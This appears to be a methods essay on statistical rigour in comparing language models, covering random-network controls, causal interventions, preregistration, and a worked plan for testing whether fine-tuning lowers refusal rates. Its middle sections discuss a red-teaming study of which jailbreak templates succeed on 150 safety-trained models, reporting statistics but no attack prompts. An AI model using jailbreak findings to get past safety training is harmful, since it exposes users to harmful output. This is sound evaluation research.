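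Untrained networks take much less compute to produce than the re-seeded copies needed to study variation between training runs, because they need no training. Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. In a comparison of two models, each needs its own set of random copies so that the researcher can compare how much training added in each model. This removes differences that come only from their architectures.

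A result can pass the shuffled-label test by a wide margin and still reveal little about a model's behaviour. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) studied small language models that had learned to associate nouns with shapes. A probe identified the right shape for the trained nouns 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Yet the models performed at chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns, so the probe had detected a real association but not the general rule.

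Causal interventions test more directly whether a model uses a direction. A researcher can steer the model with the direction, or remove the direction from its activations, and see whether its answers change. However, removing a direction may have no effect even if the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example with two internal units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing A changes nothing because B still carries the input, but setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

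Interventions need controls too, since some causal methods have produced explanations for random networks. Steering with random directions of the same length gives a baseline, much as the random latents did in Vetter and colleagues' study of harmful advice. When comparing two models, researchers should scale the added direction to each model's activations. Otherwise, the same vector may have a weaker effect in one model because that model's activations are larger.

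## Writing down predictions before the comparison

A researcher who tests 32 layers and reports the best one can correct for 32 tests, but readers can ask for that correction only if they know about the other 31. Suppose the question is whether fine-tuning changed how a model handles harmful requests, and the researcher could reasonably use any of five layers, four judges and three prompt sets. That allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 analyses. If nothing had changed and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Real analyses overlap, which lowers the chance, but it would still be about 40% if the 60 were equivalent to only ten independent tests. A paper that reports only the best analysis contains a single p-value and seems to need no correction.

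This can happen even if the researcher doesn't run all 60. Someone who looks at the first results and then switches to a judge that seems more sensible might have chosen differently with different data, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

These choices can completely change a conclusion. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe models that predict how far a social media post will spread. The models are nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because few posts do, but they explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a language model's estimates towards it. Varying the model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers gave 2,430 versions of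 the experiment. Their results ranged from a reversed effect to one well above the range found in humans. Some of that spread is probably real, since models may differ in how strongly the number affects them, but a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

Preregistration limits this freedom. The researcher records the predictions, and the rule for judging each one, before seeing the data.

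### The record in the jailbreak study

Chang and colleagues, who tested which jailbreaks work on 150 safety-trained models, wrote down their predictions before each experiment and listed the outcomes in an appendix. The table gives the main predictions. "Agreement" is the correlation between two models' failure rates across prompts, and the "seed effect" is the drop in agreement when the pretraining seed changes. An automated judge decided which responses were failures. An attack template is the wording that a jailbreak wraps around a harmful request, and one template leads another on a model if it succeeds more often.

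| Prediction | Rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement is highest within one pretraining run, lower across seeds and lowest across data recipes | This order in most of 25 recipes | All 25 | Held |
| New data lowers agreement at least as much as a new seed | Compare the two drops | 0.032 for data, 0.173 for seed | Failed |
| The seed effect shrinks as models grow | 150M above 300M above 1B parameters | 0.204, 0.211, 0.171 | Failed |
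| Human labels confirm the seed effect | Effect above zero, and no significant gap between judge and humans | 0.156 from human labels, 0.203 from the judge | Held |
| The best attack template changes with the pretraining seed | In at least a third of pairs | 73% | Held |
| Small leads between templates reverse across seeds | At least 25% of the time, and twice as often as within one run | 58.5% and 18.6% | Held |
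| A model's failures identify its pretraining run | At least 95% correct with all prompts, 80% with 50 | 100% and 98% | Held |
| One run given two kinds of safety data agrees more than two runs given the same kind | Compare the two correlations | 0.558 and 0.811 | Failed |
| Agreement follows the particular run, not its seed | None | Chosen after the first rerun | Exploratory |

Chang and colleagues' second prediction was that the data would matter at least as much as the seed. The study's main finding was that the seed mattered more, so they can hardly have steered the analysis towards the answer they expected.

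The failed prediction about safety data limits that finding. Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than a new pretraining run did, so the pretraining run matters most only when the safety training stays the same. The paper reports this failure only in its appendices, where a reader without the list of predictions could easily miss it.

Of the 17 entries in the appendix's main table, 14 came out as predicted, but that count is not very informative because some predictions could hardly have failed. One was that a certain share would not be negligible, with no threshold set for "negligible". Another was that fewer prompts would break all of a large group of models than both models of a pair, which is likely simply because each prompt has to break more models to count.

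A rule can also be precise but easy to pass. The human-label test required only that the interval for the gap between judge and humans include zero. That interval ran from −0.060 to 0.157, so the judge could have inflated the effect by an amount as large as the effect itself. A stricter rule would have required the whole interval to fall within an equivalence margin.

The rule for small leads had a different flaw. It grouped pairs of templates by an average that included both models being compared, which inflates the reversal rate for small leads. Chang and colleagues noticed this after seeing the results and regrouped the pairs by the lead on one model. With that grouping, reversals were only 1.48 times as common across seeds as within a run, which would have failed the registered rule. The later analysis is exploratory but better than the registered one, and readers can see both.

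The appendix also lists 11 changes to registered rules and 11 analyses chosen after the data came in. Some changes barely affected the results, such as averaging three pairs of same-seed runs instead of using the first pair, which moved a correlation from 0.840 to 0.844. Other changes removed a safeguard. When the team repeated a public pretraining run, the two versions' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was supposed to differ by no more than 1%. It differed by up to 4.7%, and they accepted the rerun on other grounds. They were also supposed to stop and find the cause if a check on their post-training failed, but when one did, they began training more models before they had found it.

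The appendix names no public registry, so it gives outsiders no independent way to check when the team wrote each prediction.

### Pilot data followed by fresh data

Kaplan used a lighter safeguard in the study of drift after fine-tuning. Kaplan picked two dimensions from a pilot that covered seven, and the main results for those two use only questions written after the pilot.

Suppose fine-tuning changed none of seven independent dimensions, and a researcher runs a one-sided test at the 0.05 level on the one that seems to have worsened most.

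| Data used for the test | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Pilot only | 30% |
| Pilot and an equal amount of new data, pooled | 20% |
| New data only | 5% |

The researcher picked the dimension because of noise in the pilot. The noise in the new answers is independent of the pilot's, so that dimension is no more likely than any other to look bad by chance in the new data. Pooling the pilot answers with the new ones brings the chance result back into the test. A researcher who tests two dimensions on new data, as in Kaplan's study, still has to correct for two tests.

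If the pilot and the main test use the same fine-tuned checkpoint, new questions do not remove the effect of the training seed, so a claim about the training data also needs new training runs. Even with new questions, researchers can still choose how to analyze the answers after seeing them. Some of Kaplan's results depended on whether the analysis included answers based on a misreading of the question, and a written plan could have settled that beforehand.

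### Proposals and registered studies

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of language-processing research. It proposed lists of questions for researchers to answer in advance, including how they will sample a model's errors and who will judge those errors. It also argued for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Hofman and colleagues suggest two registrations, one before training and one before anyone opens the test set. Vaccaro's template adds exact model versions, full prompts, and a history of the pilot work, including how many prompts the researchers tried.

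Several AI studies from 2026 registered their predictions, with different degrees of protection. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* uses "pre-registered" to mean that the researchers kept time-stamped local files. The researchers behind *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* used a public registry, the Open Science Framework, but disclosed that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. *From Plato to Aristotle* lists every registered prediction with its outcome, though its authors are withholding ten of the frozen files for now. For *Natural Ungrokking*, researchers trained models with three extra seeds and say they have not evaluated them, so that later predictions can be tested on unseen runs.

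Researchers can also depart from a plan by mistake. The plan for *Train After You Measure* (2026) named a model to fine-tune, but the researchers fine-tuned its generic base instead because they wrongly believed the named model's weights were not public. They reported the mistake and used the named model in a later registration.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four registered studies of the software and prompts around language models. In the fourth, they failed to record digital fingerprints of the rendered prompts before the first replication run, so they treated all its results as only descriptive. Their work began with an improvement that had already been replicated on new data. Audits later found that the software had been showing the model the reference answers in every run. Neither replication through the same software nor registering the plan could have revealed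 this.

### Whether registration changes results

The evidence on preregistration comes mostly from psychology and is mixed. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, a 2019 survey, found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies, significantly smaller than in other studies. But *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered, and found neither smaller effects nor fewer positive results. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that preregistration reduces both, which contradicts its abstract. Neither comparison is an experiment, and researchers who choose to preregister may study different questions or work more carefully anyway.

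Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a stricter version of preregistration on AI. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompts for that model. In one task, 20 models with 11 configurations each judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so the researchers counted a result as false if the model picked that day 53% of the time or more. Of 44 such results, 32 did not recur on the next model. In a second task, 17 of 23 did not recur, and in the team's own registered test, 6 of 7 across both tasks did not.

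Much of this is probably regression to the mean. With 100 diary pairs, random guessing would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. In the published table, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration reached 53%, compared with 27% of those that followed a false result, so an earlier false result hardly raised the chance of another. The protocol worked mainly because it required a new measurement.

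### Objections

**Researchers often use model diffing to find differences they could not have predicted.** Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, worry that preregistration would push the field towards safe, predictable hypotheses. But researchers can still explore freely if the plan covers only the confirmation step. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as, for example, preregistered, exploratory or pilot, so readers can tell which results tested a prediction that could have failed. Søgaard and colleagues would limit preregistration to work where a false positive could do serious harm. A claim that a model is still safe after fine-tuning would seem to qualify, but the harmful error there is missing a real difference, so the plan also needs enough statistical power to detect one.

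**Models change quickly**, and a plan may be out of date before the study ends. In the protocol from Thomas and colleagues, a new model release serves as the fresh data, and the average wait for one among their models was 14.5 days. This helps with general claims about language models, but someone comparing two particular checkpoints needs new prompts or new training seeds, because testing a new model would answer a different question.

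A vague plan, such as a prediction without a threshold, leaves researchers most of their freedom to choose a conclusion after seeing the results. They can reduce that freedom by writing out the possible conclusions beforehand. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) did this for three possible outcomes after a pilot with 40 neurons, before extending the study to 400.

People can write a "plan" after seeing the results, or register several plans and show only one. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing fully prevents this. A public time stamp helps, but it proves only when someone filed the plan, not whether they had already run the comparison. Using data that did not exist at filing, such as answers from an unreleased model, gives stronger protection.

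### A plan for one comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether fine-tuning a chat model on customer-service conversations makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The base model here is the chat model before this extra training. The researcher would publicly file the following plan before training the copies or collecting any answers.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | This fine-tuning lowers this base model's refusal rate on harmful requests |
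| Seeds | Ten fine-tuned copies that differ only in seed |
| Null comparison | Two separate sets of answers from the base model, put through the whole analysis |
| Primary measure | Average refusal rate of the ten copies minus that of the base model, on 1,000 new requests with five answers each and one named judge and judge prompt |
| Unclear answers | Count as non-refusals |
| Correction | None for the single primary measure; Holm's procedure across four secondary measures, one for each type of request |
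| No difference | The 90% interval lies entirely within ±3 points |

The researcher can use a pilot to choose the judge and its prompt, but then discards the pilot's requests and training runs. If the null comparison gives a significant difference, the researcher looks for a fault before examining the fine-tuned copies. A significant difference will occur about 5% of the time even if there is no fault.

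The number of copies needed depends on how much refusal rates vary between fine-tuning seeds. In the jailbreak study, the standard deviation between post-training seeds was 2.1 points, so ten copies contribute a standard error of 2.1/√10 = 0.66 points. If the difference on a single request has a standard deviation of 20 points, 1,000 independent requests contribute 20/√1,000 = 0.63 points. The combined standard error is √(0.66² + 0.63²) = 0.92 points. With a t-distribution on nine degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is about ±2.1 points and the 90% interval about ±1.7.

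| Measured change | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | −5.7 to −2.3 | −6.1 to −1.9 | Refusals fell |
| −1.8 | −3.5 to −0.1 | −3.9 to +0.3 | Inconclusive |
| −0.8 | −2.5 to +0.9 | −2.9 to +1.3 | No difference larger than 3 points |

This design has about an 85% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points, and about the same chance of concluding "no difference" if the true change is zero. With five copies, the chance of correctly concluding "no difference" falls to about 40%.

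The claim covers one base model and does not identify the customer-service content as the cause, since any fine-tuning might have had the same effect. To test whether the content matters, the researcher would add ten copies fine-tuned on other harmless conversations and use the difference between the two groups as the primary measure.
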